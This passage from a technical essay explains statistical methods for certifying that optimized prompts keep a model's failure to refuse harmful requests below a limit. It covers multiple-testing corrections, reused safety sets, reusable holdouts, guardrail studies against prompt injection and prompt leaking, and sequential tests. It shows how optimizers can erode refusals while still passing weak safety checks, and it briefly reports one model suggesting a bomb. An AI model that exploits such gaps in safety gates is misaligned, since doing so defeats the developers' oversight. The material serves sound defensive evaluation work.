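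2. Test the candidates and compute a p-value for each, which is the chance that a candidate exactly at the limit would do at least this well. For a clean result on n requests, it is (1 − limit)ⁿ.
3. Certify the candidates whose p-value is at most δ/N. The list of certified candidates may be empty.
4. Return any certified candidate, for example the one with the best task score.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the certified list is within the limit. When this holds, any choice from the list is within the limit, even if the developer reuses the same data to choose. The guarantee therefore covers the candidate with the best task score. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level would not guarantee this.

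In the earlier pool of 100 candidates, a 2% limit makes the 30 that fail 5% of the time unsafe and the 70 that fail 1% of the time acceptable. With δ = 5%, a candidate must complete 377 requests without a failure to be certified. An unsafe candidate has almost no chance of doing so, and the 91% risk nearly disappears even if the unsafe candidates have the best task scores. But an acceptable candidate has only a 2.3% chance of passing, and in about one round in five no candidate passes. With 1,000 requests per candidate, the developer can permit up to six failures. Each acceptable candidate then has about a 13% chance of passing, and at least one passes in almost every round.

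The p-value in step 2 assumes that each reply is either a failure or not. If a grader instead gives each reply a harm score between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a p-value formula that needs only the average score, the number of replies and the limit. All the p-values assume that the requests are drawn independently from the population the limit applies to. The developer must also fix the list of candidates without using the safety results.

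Some developers can avoid the correction by testing the candidates in a fixed order. They test each one at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. This controls the error because an unsafe candidate can enter the list only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance. Developers can choose any order that doesn't depend on the safety results.

The order still affects how useful the procedure is. If the developer starts with the candidate that has the highest task score and it is unsafe, the procedure will probably stop before certifying anything. If the developer starts with the prompts most likely to be safe, such as the smallest edits to the current prompt, the candidates with the best task scores may come late in the order. An unlucky result for a good candidate can also end the search early. A compromise is to start at several points in the order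 and divide the 5% among them. With four starting points, each candidate needs 437 clean requests for a 1% limit.

### What certification costs

To certify a failure rate below 1% with no failures, a candidate needs n clean requests, where 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/N. This gives

n ≥ ln(N/0.05) / −ln(0.99)

which is roughly 100 × (3 + ln N). The table also shows how often good candidates pass.

| Candidates | Level per candidate | Clean requests needed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Total replies |
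|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 74% | 22% | 299 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 | 55% | 5% | 11,940 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 47% | 2% | 75,700 |

The number of requests per candidate grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates, N. Going from 1 candidate to 100 multiplies it by about 2.5. The total number of runs grows faster because every candidate runs on every request. Testing 20 candidates takes more runs than the 7,051 rollouts in the longest GEPA search with Qwen3 8B. A developer can avoid some of these runs by dropping a candidate at its first failure, since it can no longer pass.

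The low pass rates are also a problem. With 100 candidates, the check rejects 98% of those whose failure rate is half the limit. Permitting a few failures raises the pass rate, as it does for a single candidate, but requires still more requests. Each candidate added to a round makes the test stricter for all of them, so even harmless additions make it more likely that acceptable candidates are rejected.

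If a candidate must pass in every category of harm, the developer needs to correct only for the number of candidates, not the number of categories. The reason is the same as in a non-inferiority gate.

### An early use on prompts

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, applied these ideas to choosing a prompt. They compute an upper bound on each prompt's risk, keep the prompts whose bound is below a limit, and choose among those by some other score. They used Learn then Test to bound the average error rate of a coding prompt. For limits on the worst replies, as in their chatbot case study, they used a related method.

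The case study compared 20 prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, using 3,500 user messages. One program scored the helpfulness of each reply and another scored its toxicity from 0 to 1. A prompt met the requirement if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of its replies would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. On new messages, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score overall broke this limit, while the most helpful prompt among those that had met the requirement stayed within it.

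When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster and kill everyone on it, the model suggested a bomb under the first prompt, which tells it to be accurate, wise and friendly, but refused under the second, which tells it to be positive, informative and kind. The two prompts look almost equally harmless. This is one exchange with an older model, but it shows that the highest-scoring prompt can be less safe than another, and that reading the prompts may not reveal which is less safe.

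The study measured toxicity rather than refusals, and it allowed up to 7.5% of replies to exceed the toxicity limit, which is loose for a refusal check. A 1% limit on failures would need a much stricter bound. Zollo and colleagues also warn that no prompt may meet the requirement, and the developer would then have to improve the system or accept a weaker limit. The bound also depends on how accurately the scoring program measures toxicity.

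A bound computed from ordinary messages may not hold for hostile ones. Zollo and colleagues computed a bound on median toxicity from ordinary messages and applied it to messages that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The true median was slightly above the bound. They then used about 39,000 unscored hostile messages to adjust for the difference between the two kinds of message. The adjusted bound held, but it was about 19 times the measured median.

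### Evidence from two searches

Most experiments on selection measure task accuracy, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues measured refusals directly in *The Safety Operator* (September 2026). They searched for text to add to a one-sentence safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to reduce both successful attacks and needless refusals of harmless requests. During the search, they saved every version that appeared to beat the original instruction on both measures, based on one reply to each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

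The search for readable text produced 65 apparent improvements. Dherin and colleagues tested these on 200 new requests, with five replies to each, and only 31 still beat the original on both measures. Two other searches each produced 11 apparent improvements, of which 10 held up. One of these searches allowed unreadable strings of text, and the other directly adjusted the model's numerical representation of the instruction.

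The selection set was small relative to the effects being measured. The original instruction let about 15.6% of attacks on that set succeed, so with 100 requests the standard error of one measured rate is about 3.6 points. Among the 31 versions whose improvements held on new requests, the largest reduction in attack success on those requests was 3.0 points. Testing every version on the same requests removes some of the noise, but a search that saves every apparent gain will still save many that are due to chance. In the two searches where most improvements held, the best versions significantly reduced both measures.

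The 31 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. A version counted as a success if both measured changes were in the right direction, whether or not they were significant, and one of the 31 lowered attack success by only 0.01 points. If errors on the two measures were independent, a version with no true effect would meet this standard about a quarter of the time. The observed share of 48% suggests that some of the improvements were real, but the 65 versions are far from independent trials because they came from related searches and were all compared with the same measurement of the original.

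In an analysis published in November 2026, Marchenko and Somov examined whether optimizers overlook better prompts because their scores are noisy. They used 12 runs of four optimizers, which had produced a total of 152 candidate prompts for recognizing toxic comments in six languages. For each run, they compared the prompt that the optimizer returned with the best of the other candidates, measured by accuracy in the lowest-scoring language.

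Marchenko and Somov first used the same test data to find the best alternative and to measure its advantage. By this measure, the optimizers seemed to have lost 2.1 points on average. But choosing the alternative with the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate its advantage, an effect called the winner's curse. They therefore picked the alternative on one half of the test data and measured its advantage on the other half, over 200 splits. The average loss became −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.1. Almost all of the apparent loss came from the winner's curse in the analysis.

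The two studies are compatible. When candidates are nearly equal, the winner's measured score can be much too high, but choosing the wrong winner does little harm because the others are about as good. In the formula, this is the case where s is close to zero. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the candidates within each run were practically equivalent in accuracy on this task.

They may still have differed in refusals. Prompts with the same task accuracy can have very different failure rates, and a safety gate exists to catch the exceptions. The analysis also covers only one task and one model, and it can't rule out an average loss of up to 1.1 points. A change of that size is small for accuracy, but it would double the failures of a prompt that fails 1% of harmful requests.

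## Reusing one safety set over many rounds

The Bonferroni correction and Learn then Test assume that the developer lists the candidates before seeing any safety results. An optimizer that runs for many rounds breaks this assumption because each round's results affect what it proposes next. If every round uses the same safety set, the search gradually adapts to those particular requests.

### How a search adapts to its safety set

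Suppose there are 100 kinds of harmful request, each making up 1% of the population, and the safety set is a random sample of 50 requests. With the starting prompt, the model refuses all harmful requests. In each round the optimizer adds an instruction that happens to make the model comply with a different kind of request, and it keeps the instruction if the model still refuses all 50 requests in the safety set. The safety set contains no requests of a given kind with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so the optimizer keeps about six of the first ten instructions. The model then complies with about 6% of harmful requests, and after 100 rounds with about 60%, but it still refuses every request in the safety set.

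Correcting for 100 candidates doesn't help. With no failures on 50 requests, the corrected upper bound is 14.1%, less than a quarter of the true failure rate. The correction covers the 100 candidates that the optimizer tested, but a different safety set would have led it to test different ones. The optimizer used the safety results to select the final prompt from the enormous number of combinations that the search could have reached.

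The example is artificial because real edits don't switch off one kind of refusal at a time, but ordinary optimizers also keep any edit that passes and build on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe the same problem in machine learning and statistics in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The usual corrections for multiple tests fail when earlier results determine what is tested next.

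### Reading the failures or learning only the verdict

The problem is worst when the optimizer can read the requests that a candidate failed. A developer using GEPA might include safety-check transcripts among those its language model reads. Suppose a candidate fails 5% of harmful requests in general and three of the 50 in the safety set. The language model reads the three failures and adds a rule against each. If the rules are narrow, the next candidate refuses all 50 requests but still fails nearly 5% of new ones. A candidate with a 5% failure rate that had not been revised using these requests would have a 7.7% chance of refusing all 50.

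An optimizer that can read the safety set may write a rule that covers only the requests in that set. The new candidate is then almost certain to pass at any significance level. A broad rule, such as refusing phishing emails in any form, could be a real improvement, but results on the same set can't distinguish it from a narrow one. The developer therefore needs two sets of harmful requests, one that the optimizer can learn from and another that it can't access.

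The optimizer can still adapt to the second set by learning which candidates passed, as in the example with 100 kinds of request. This leak is smaller, and the developer can calculate a correction for it. Dwork and colleagues argue that if the results so far fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories. Once we fix the optimizer's random choices, each history leads to one next candidate. A search of T rounds that learns only "pass" or "fail" could therefore test at most 2ᵀ − 1 different candidates, and the developer can account for all of them by dividing the permitted error by that number.

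The table shows how many clean requests each candidate needs to meet a 1% limit on the failure rate, with at most a 5% chance of any false pass.

| Rounds, one candidate each | List fixed in advance | Each candidate depends on earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 528 | 988 |
| 20 | 597 | 1,678 |
| 100 | 757 | 7,195 |

Each further round adds about 69 requests. In the example with 100 kinds of request, this correction gives an upper bound of 76% for the final prompt. The bound is correct, since the true rate is about 60%, but it is useless in practice.

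The search needs fewer clean requests if few candidates pass, because there are then fewer possible histories. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about protected data and limits how often the rarer answer may occur. If a 100-round search must stop after its fifth accepted candidate, it needs about 2,110 clean requests instead of 7,195. If it must stop after the first, it needs only 757, the same as for a fixed list, because each attempt can follow only one history, in which every earlier candidate failed.

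### How far reuse inflates scores

In experiments published in October 2026, Hu and Tang measured how reuse affects task accuracy. They had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters improve their own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and kept the best version if it beat the current one. The selection set stayed the same throughout the run. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

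Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items. They fixed their hypotheses and design before the main study and ran each condition eight times. The model read mistakes from a separate pool of 256 items, so the selection set influenced the search only through the choice of which version to keep.

| Task and model | Real gain, 16 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
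|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out items. With 256, they were 1 to 5 points higher. This reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 also had the most misleading result, with the selection score on 16 items rising by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

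The inflation grew over the rounds. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points relative to the starting instruction in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in the second half of the run. With 256 items, the averages were 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7.

In earlier exploratory runs, the model read mistakes from the selection set itself. Inflation in the second half was 16.5 points with 16 items and 7.3 with 64, compared with 13.6 and 7.2 in the main study. Reading the items seems to have added little inflation here, though the two studies also differed in other ways. The program rejected instructions longer than 180 words, which left little room for a separate rule about each mistake.

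Hu and Tang tried two stricter rules for accepting a new version. One required a significant McNemar test, and the other chose the best version on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half. Neither rule reliably improved the final instructions, perhaps partly because every round reused the same items. But in one small exploratory comparison, drawing a new selection set each round gave a real gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for reusing the same set. Hu and Tang suggest that a reused set can make the search more cautious, because a new version has to beat a current one whose score is already too high. They call this lock-in, but their experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

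### The same effect in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with newer models, five times per condition. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The reported gain is the improvement on the validation set, which the optimizer uses to choose its final prompt, and the real gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out items. The GEPA results are from when each run had scored 2,250 examples.

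| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A 16-item validation set overstated GEPA's gain by up to 26.5 points and MIPROv2's by up to 6.6. This doesn't contradict GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets. The small set didn't make GEPA's final prompts detectably worse, because scoring each candidate took less computation and GEPA could collect 91 candidates instead of 9. For MIPROv2 on TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain.

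Starting from an already good prompt made GEPA's reports even less informative. With 16 validation items, it reported a 25-point gain on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

The experiments also show that Hu and Tang's winner's-curse formula, which uses the number of candidates in the pool, can be far off. It was too low for GEPA, whose earlier scores shape its later candidates. For the 16-item GEPA runs in the table, it predicted overstatements of 14.1 and 12.6 points, but the observed values were 26.5 and 18.8. For MIPROv2, which chooses from instructions written in advance, it predicted 9.0 and 7.7 points, and the observed values were 5.5 and 6.6. The observed values are uncertain because each condition had only five runs.

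### What a small audit fixes

A simple remedy is to score the starting and current instructions on items not used in the search. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection items, after 19 rounds. The reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average, and the typical error of a single report (the root-mean-square error) was 15.5 points. An audit with 64 new items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search.

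An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, which was 6.2 points. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduced the error only to 4.4 points. An audit removes the bias from selection, but a small audit set still has sampling error.

### What carries over to refusals

Hu and Tang's results all concern task accuracy. The winner's curse should affect refusals too, but its size will differ because a measured failure rate can't fall below zero. If a prompt fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests, luck can lower the measured rate by at most two points. That is small compared with an inflation of 13 to 20 points, but it is enough to make the prompt appear to have no failures.

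Lock-in also offers less protection for safety checks than for task scores. A candidate has to beat the current prompt's task score to replace it, which is hard if that score was lucky, but it only has to match a clean result to pass a safety gate. If the current prompt's clean result was lucky, a small edit will probably get one too, because the safety set is missing the requests that the current prompt fails. For example, suppose the current prompt always fails the same 5% of requests and an edit adds another 1%. If the current prompt has a clean result on 50 requests, the edited version has a 59% chance of a clean result on the same requests, but only a 4.5% chance on 50 new ones.

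An audit of 64 requests would also give an unbiased estimate of the refusal rate, but it would have little power to detect low failure rates. A prompt that fails 2% of the time would still refuse all 64 requests about 27% of the time. Even if a prompt refuses all 64, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 4.6%. Certifying a 1% limit at the same confidence level still takes at least 299 requests.

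If developers resume the search after a failed audit and try again on the same requests, those requests no longer form an audit set, because the developers have already used them to reject a candidate. Developers can still allow a few attempts if they plan for them and nobody uses the failed requests to improve the prompt. With up to five attempts, ending at the first pass, each prompt must handle 459 requests without a failure to support a 1% limit, instead of 299.

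### Reporting the result of a whole search

Another approach is to estimate how well the search procedure performs, instead of one winning prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of items that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits the pool in half, uses scores on one half to weight the prompts, and measures their weighted average performance on the other half. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results. It then estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the items, which also accounts for the effect of chance on the prompts' weights.

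Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The highest score on the evaluation pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Across the 44 cases that combined mathematics with random search, the highest score correctly showed whether the tuned system was better than the default in 21, and SIREN did so in 42.

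The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which spreads weight widely. With the settings in the experiments, two prompts with accuracies of 35% and 30% would get weights of about 51% and 49%. The estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and part of the gap between it and the highest score comes from measuring a different quantity rather than from error. The paper acknowledges this and separately compares each method with its own target.

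A refusal check needs to measure the failure rate of the one prompt the developer releases. An average over the shortlist could be 1% even if that prompt fails 5% of the time. SIREN's intervals also rely on large-sample theory, which works poorly when failures are rare, so SIREN is better suited to reporting the task gain. If the developer has new harmful requests, it is simpler to compute an exact upper bound on the chosen prompt's own failure rate.

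### Protecting the data with a reusable holdout

To check many candidates during the search, a developer can limit what the optimizer learns from each check. Dwork and colleagues call this a reusable holdout. It builds on theory from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which borrows methods from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics that reveal little about any one record.

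Their main procedure, Thresholdout, uses two data sets. The analyst can study the training set freely but can access the holdout set only through the procedure. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the scores agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, which itself includes random noise, the candidate probably overfits the training set. Thresholdout then returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

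Agreement reveals very little about the holdout set, so the number of checks can grow exponentially with the set's size, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit on disagreements as a weakness and proposes an alternative that also covers a wider class of hypotheses.

These guarantees are too loose for rare refusal failures. One of the conditions in the simpler version of Dwork and colleagues' guarantee is that the holdout set contain at least

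n ≥ ln(6/β) / τ²

examples, where τ is the permitted error in the score and β the probability of exceeding it. With τ = 1 percentage point and β = 5%, this is about 48,000 harmful requests, before allowing for the budget and the noise. The formula has to work for any average score, including one near 50%, where sampling error is largest. A method designed for counts of rare failures can do better.

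### Certifying prompts during or after the search

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (November 2026) applied such a method to prompts for a guardrail, a language model that reads a message or reply and answers only BLOCK or ALLOW. A missed attack is a harmful item that the guardrail allows. This resembles a refusal failure, but the study doesn't measure an assistant's refusals because the guardrail only classifies text and doesn't answer requests.

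Jawad and colleagues compare two procedures. CPS (certified prompt search) finishes searching before it certifies anything. It runs GEPA on 20 random samples of the training data to get 20 prompts. It uses Learn then Test on separate data to certify the prompts whose missed-attack rate is below the limit. It returns the certified prompt that allows the largest number of harmless items.

CPS returns nothing if none of its 20 prompts qualifies. CRISP, the other procedure, uses certification results to guide the search. In each of 20 rounds it rewrites its best certified prompt to block fewer harmless items, and rewrites its safest uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. The language model that does the rewriting sees examples only from the training data. Each new prompt then goes through Guess-and-Check, a form of reusable holdout:

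1. Guess. Calculate an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If it is above the limit, reject the prompt without using the protected data.
2. Check. Otherwise, calculate the same kind of bound from the protected data. If the training bound is higher, release the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. Round. If the check fails, release a rounded version of the protected result plus a safety allowance. If the data no longer permit a useful rounding, stop the search.

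The method divides the total permitted error, 10% in this study, among all the histories the search could produce. A successful check adds only one possible outcome, so a run of successes lowers the error level for later checks relatively little, from 3.7% at the first check to about 0.03% after ten successes. A failed check lowers it more because the rounded result could have taken many values, each leading to a different next prompt.

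The experiments used four data sets, each split randomly 20:60:20. The table shows the number of attacks in each part.

| Data set | What the guardrail should block | Training | Certification | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in documents | 301 | 903 | 294 |
| Deepset | Direct attempts to override instructions | 58 | 149 | 55 |
| SPL | Replies that leak a confidential prompt | 53 | 140 | 52 |
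| SID | Replies that reveal private information | 299 | 889 | 306 |

Jawad and colleagues tested two guardrail models on BIPIA and Deepset with limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks, giving 12 settings. CPS certified a prompt in 8 of them and CRISP in all 12. Three of CPS's four failures were at the 10% limit. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data.

| Guardrail model and limit | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless items allowed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless items allowed |
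|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini, 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | none certified | none certified | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | none certified | none certified | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Ordinary GEPA, which optimized average accuracy, missed 33% of attacks with GPT-4o mini and 40% with GPT-5.4 mini. CRISP's advantage is that it can keep looking for a prompt that qualifies, but its prompts aren't always more useful. In the first row, CRISP blocked 42% of harmless items, compared with 16% for CPS.

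Jawad and colleagues also repeated the BIPIA experiment with CRISP on 50 random splits. At the 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 stayed within the limit on the test data. At the 30% limit, all 50 did. The guarantee is only 90%, so the method seems cautious in practice. However, the splits came from the same pool of examples, so they are not independent trials.

Jawad and colleagues used only the 30% limit on SPL and SID, the two tasks that screen replies. Both procedures met that limit, but so did ordinary optimizers.

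### How far these limits are from 1%

A 10% limit is ten times the 1% failure rate used in most examples above. On BIPIA, a 10% limit would let CPS certify a prompt that missed about 67 of the 903 attacks, while a 1% limit would allow at most one miss. On Deepset, even a perfect result on 149 attacks would give a bound of 3.5%, which is above the 1% limit.

CRISP could not have certified anything at 1%, because its largest training set had 301 attacks. On its first check, Guess-and-Check needs at least 329 training attacks with no misses before it uses the protected data. After ten successful checks, it would need 806. The certification set would have to be larger still, because its bound has to be lower than the training bound. For comparison, a 20-round search that reveals only pass or fail needs 1,678 protected requests under the simpler counting argument, with a permitted error of 5%.

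The guarantees also depend on conditions that a prompt optimizer may not meet. The protected examples must be independent draws from the same population as the attacks that arrive after release, and a change in the guardrail model or the mix of attacks can invalidate the result. The guardrail ran at temperature zero and gave one fixed answer to each item, whereas an assistant's replies often vary. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who rewrite a request until it works. Jawad and colleagues tested such rewriting separately, with 30 attacks and up to 100 variants of each. The CRISP prompt for the 10% limit missed at most 7%, and the GEPA prompt missed about 80%.

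### Small drops that add up

A search can also lower the refusal rate over many rounds even when every test result is correct. Suppose the original prompt refuses 99% of harmful requests and the developer tolerates a drop of one percentage point. In each round, the optimizer finds a candidate that does better on the task but has a refusal rate half a point lower. The non-inferiority test compares this candidate with the latest accepted prompt and, given enough requests, correctly shows that the drop is below one point.

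| After round | True refusal rate | Drop from the latest prompt | Drop from the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 98.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 97.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 94.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

All ten candidates pass, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 6%. A larger safety set makes this more likely, because a more precise test is more likely to pass a candidate with a half-point drop. Comparing each candidate with the original prompt would stop the decline, because the second candidate is exactly at the margin and would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The third would have an even lower chance.

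Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each trial only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update could lower either measure by up to five points if it improved the other. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. When the test compared each update with the latest version, both measures ended well below where they started.

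A prompt optimizer makes a similar trade when it accepts a small drop in refusals for a gain on the task. However, the updates in the medical simulation were bad by design, while an optimizer's candidate prompts may raise or lower refusals.

Comparing with the original version has a weakness too, because it can miss a decline from a later, better version. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the updates improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A test against the original accepted almost everything, because even the poor updates were no worse than the weak starting version. The test against the latest version did better. Feng and colleagues recommend a stricter policy, which requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. In their simulations, this policy controlled the decline and still approved most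 of the useful updates.

For refusals, suppose the original prompt refuses 97% of harmful requests, a later one reaches 99%, and the margin is one point. Ignoring sampling error, the three policies permit these rates:

| Each candidate must be within one point of | Lowest refusal rate permitted |
|---|---|
| The latest accepted prompt | No lower limit over many rounds |
| The original prompt | 96% |
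| Every accepted prompt | 98% |

The last policy preserves improvements but makes it harder for a candidate to pass, because the candidate must succeed in more comparisons. If the safety set stays the same, the policy needs no extra replies, because the developer can keep the replies generated with earlier prompts. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem of reuse by testing each update on newly collected data. A developer who did this with prompts would also have to run the earlier prompts on the new requests.

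Protected requests are still needed even with the right prompt for comparison. In the example with 100 kinds of request, the model refuses all 50 requests in the safety set under both the original prompt and the one from round ten. The measured drop in refusal rate is therefore zero, although the true drop is about six percentage points.

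## Stopping a check early

A safety check doesn't always need every request in the set. If a candidate fails three of its first five harmful requests, there is little reason to run the other 295. In a sequential test, the results so far determine when to stop. This can greatly reduce the number of requests, but the developer has to plan for analyzing the data repeatedly.

### Why repeated looks are unsafe

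An ordinary test has its stated error rate only if the developer looks at the result once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe prompts, tests for a difference after each fifth of the requests, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the two-sided 5% level. Because any of the five tests could produce a false positive, the probability of getting one rises to about 14%. Ten looks raise it to about 19%, and twenty to about 25%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who never stopped checking the p-value would be certain to find a significant result eventually, even with no real difference.

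These extra false positives are false alarms in an alarm test, but in a certifying test they are false passes, which are more dangerous. Suppose a developer wants to certify a 1% limit and a candidate fails one of the first 299 requests. The developer extends the sample to 473 requests, where the 95% rule permits one failure, and keeps extending it after each further failure. Each row of this table would be a valid test if the developer had chosen it in advance and used only that row.

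| Requests so far | Failures permitted | Chance that a candidate with a 1% failure rate has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 11.8% |

Clinical researchers avoid this problem with group-sequential designs, which fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each one. With five looks, Pocock's design (1977) uses a level of about 1.6% at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming design (1979) makes early stopping very hard, with a level that starts at about 0.0005% and rises to about 4.1% at the last look. Both keep the overall false-positive probability at 5%. Compared with a single-look test, a trial with 80% power that never stops early needs about 23% more observations under Pocock's design and about 3% more under O'Brien-Fleming. These designs suit a check that sends requests in a few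 large batches, but the standard levels rely on a normal approximation and need to be replaced with exact ones when failures are rare.

### Wald's test after every request

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, allows a look after every request. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, here 1% and 3%, and tracks how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results:

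ratio = (0.03 / 0.01)^failures × (0.97 / 0.99)^refusals

Each failure triples the ratio, and each refusal lowers it by about 2%. To keep both error rates at about 5%, the developer rejects the candidate when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19. The test continues while the ratio is between these values.

| Failures so far | Reject if they all occur within the first | Pass if there are no more by request |
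|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 145 |
| 1 | – | 200 |
| 2 | – | 254 |
| 3 | 20 | 309 |
| 4 | 75 | 364 |
| 5 | 129 | 419 |

A candidate with no failures passes after 145 requests, and one with three failures in the first 20 is rejected. On average, the test uses about 290 requests if the true failure rate is 1% and about 200 if it is 3%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 490, by the normal approximation. The averages come from Wald's approximate formulas, which ignore how far the last failure pushes the likelihood ratio past the limit, so rejection takes somewhat longer in practice.

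A fixed test that allows no failures could rule out a 3% rate with 99 clean requests. But it would reject a candidate with a 1% failure rate 63% of the time, because a single failure ends the test. Wald's test requires 46 more clean requests, but a good candidate can still pass after an unlucky failure.

### Bad candidates are cheap to reject

One failure offsets the evidence from about 54 refusals, so a bad candidate can fail the test quickly, but even a perfect candidate has to refuse 145 requests to pass. The refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent fell to 54.4%, and at that rate a candidate reaches three failures after about seven requests on average.

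| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 150 |
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 200 |
| 1% | 95% | 290 |
| 1.8% | 50% | 390 |
| 3% | 5% | 200 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 80 |

The test takes longest when the true failure rate lies between the two chosen rates, because failures and refusals then roughly cancel out. At 1.8%, the test uses about 390 requests on average and passes the candidate half the time. Wald's 5% limits don't apply in this range, so a candidate that fails 2% of the time has a 38% chance of passing.

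A developer who wants to enforce a 1% limit should set the unacceptable failure rate at 1% and the acceptable rate lower. With an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a candidate that never fails needs 585 requests to pass. The test averages about 1,700 requests when the true failure rate is 0.5% and 1,360 when it is 1%, compared with about 3,130 for a fixed-size test. Early stopping therefore roughly halves the number of requests, but good candidates still need many to pass. The developer can also set a maximum number of requests and keep the current prompt if the test reaches it without a decision. This rejects some good candidates but can't increase false passes.

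### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the developer looks at the results and whenever the test stops. One way to build such a test is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

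Suppose the null hypothesis is that the candidate fails at least 3% of the time. After each request, the gambler's wealth changes as follows:

- after a refusal: wealth × 0.99/0.97, a gain of about 2%
- after a failure: wealth × 0.01/0.03, a loss of two thirds

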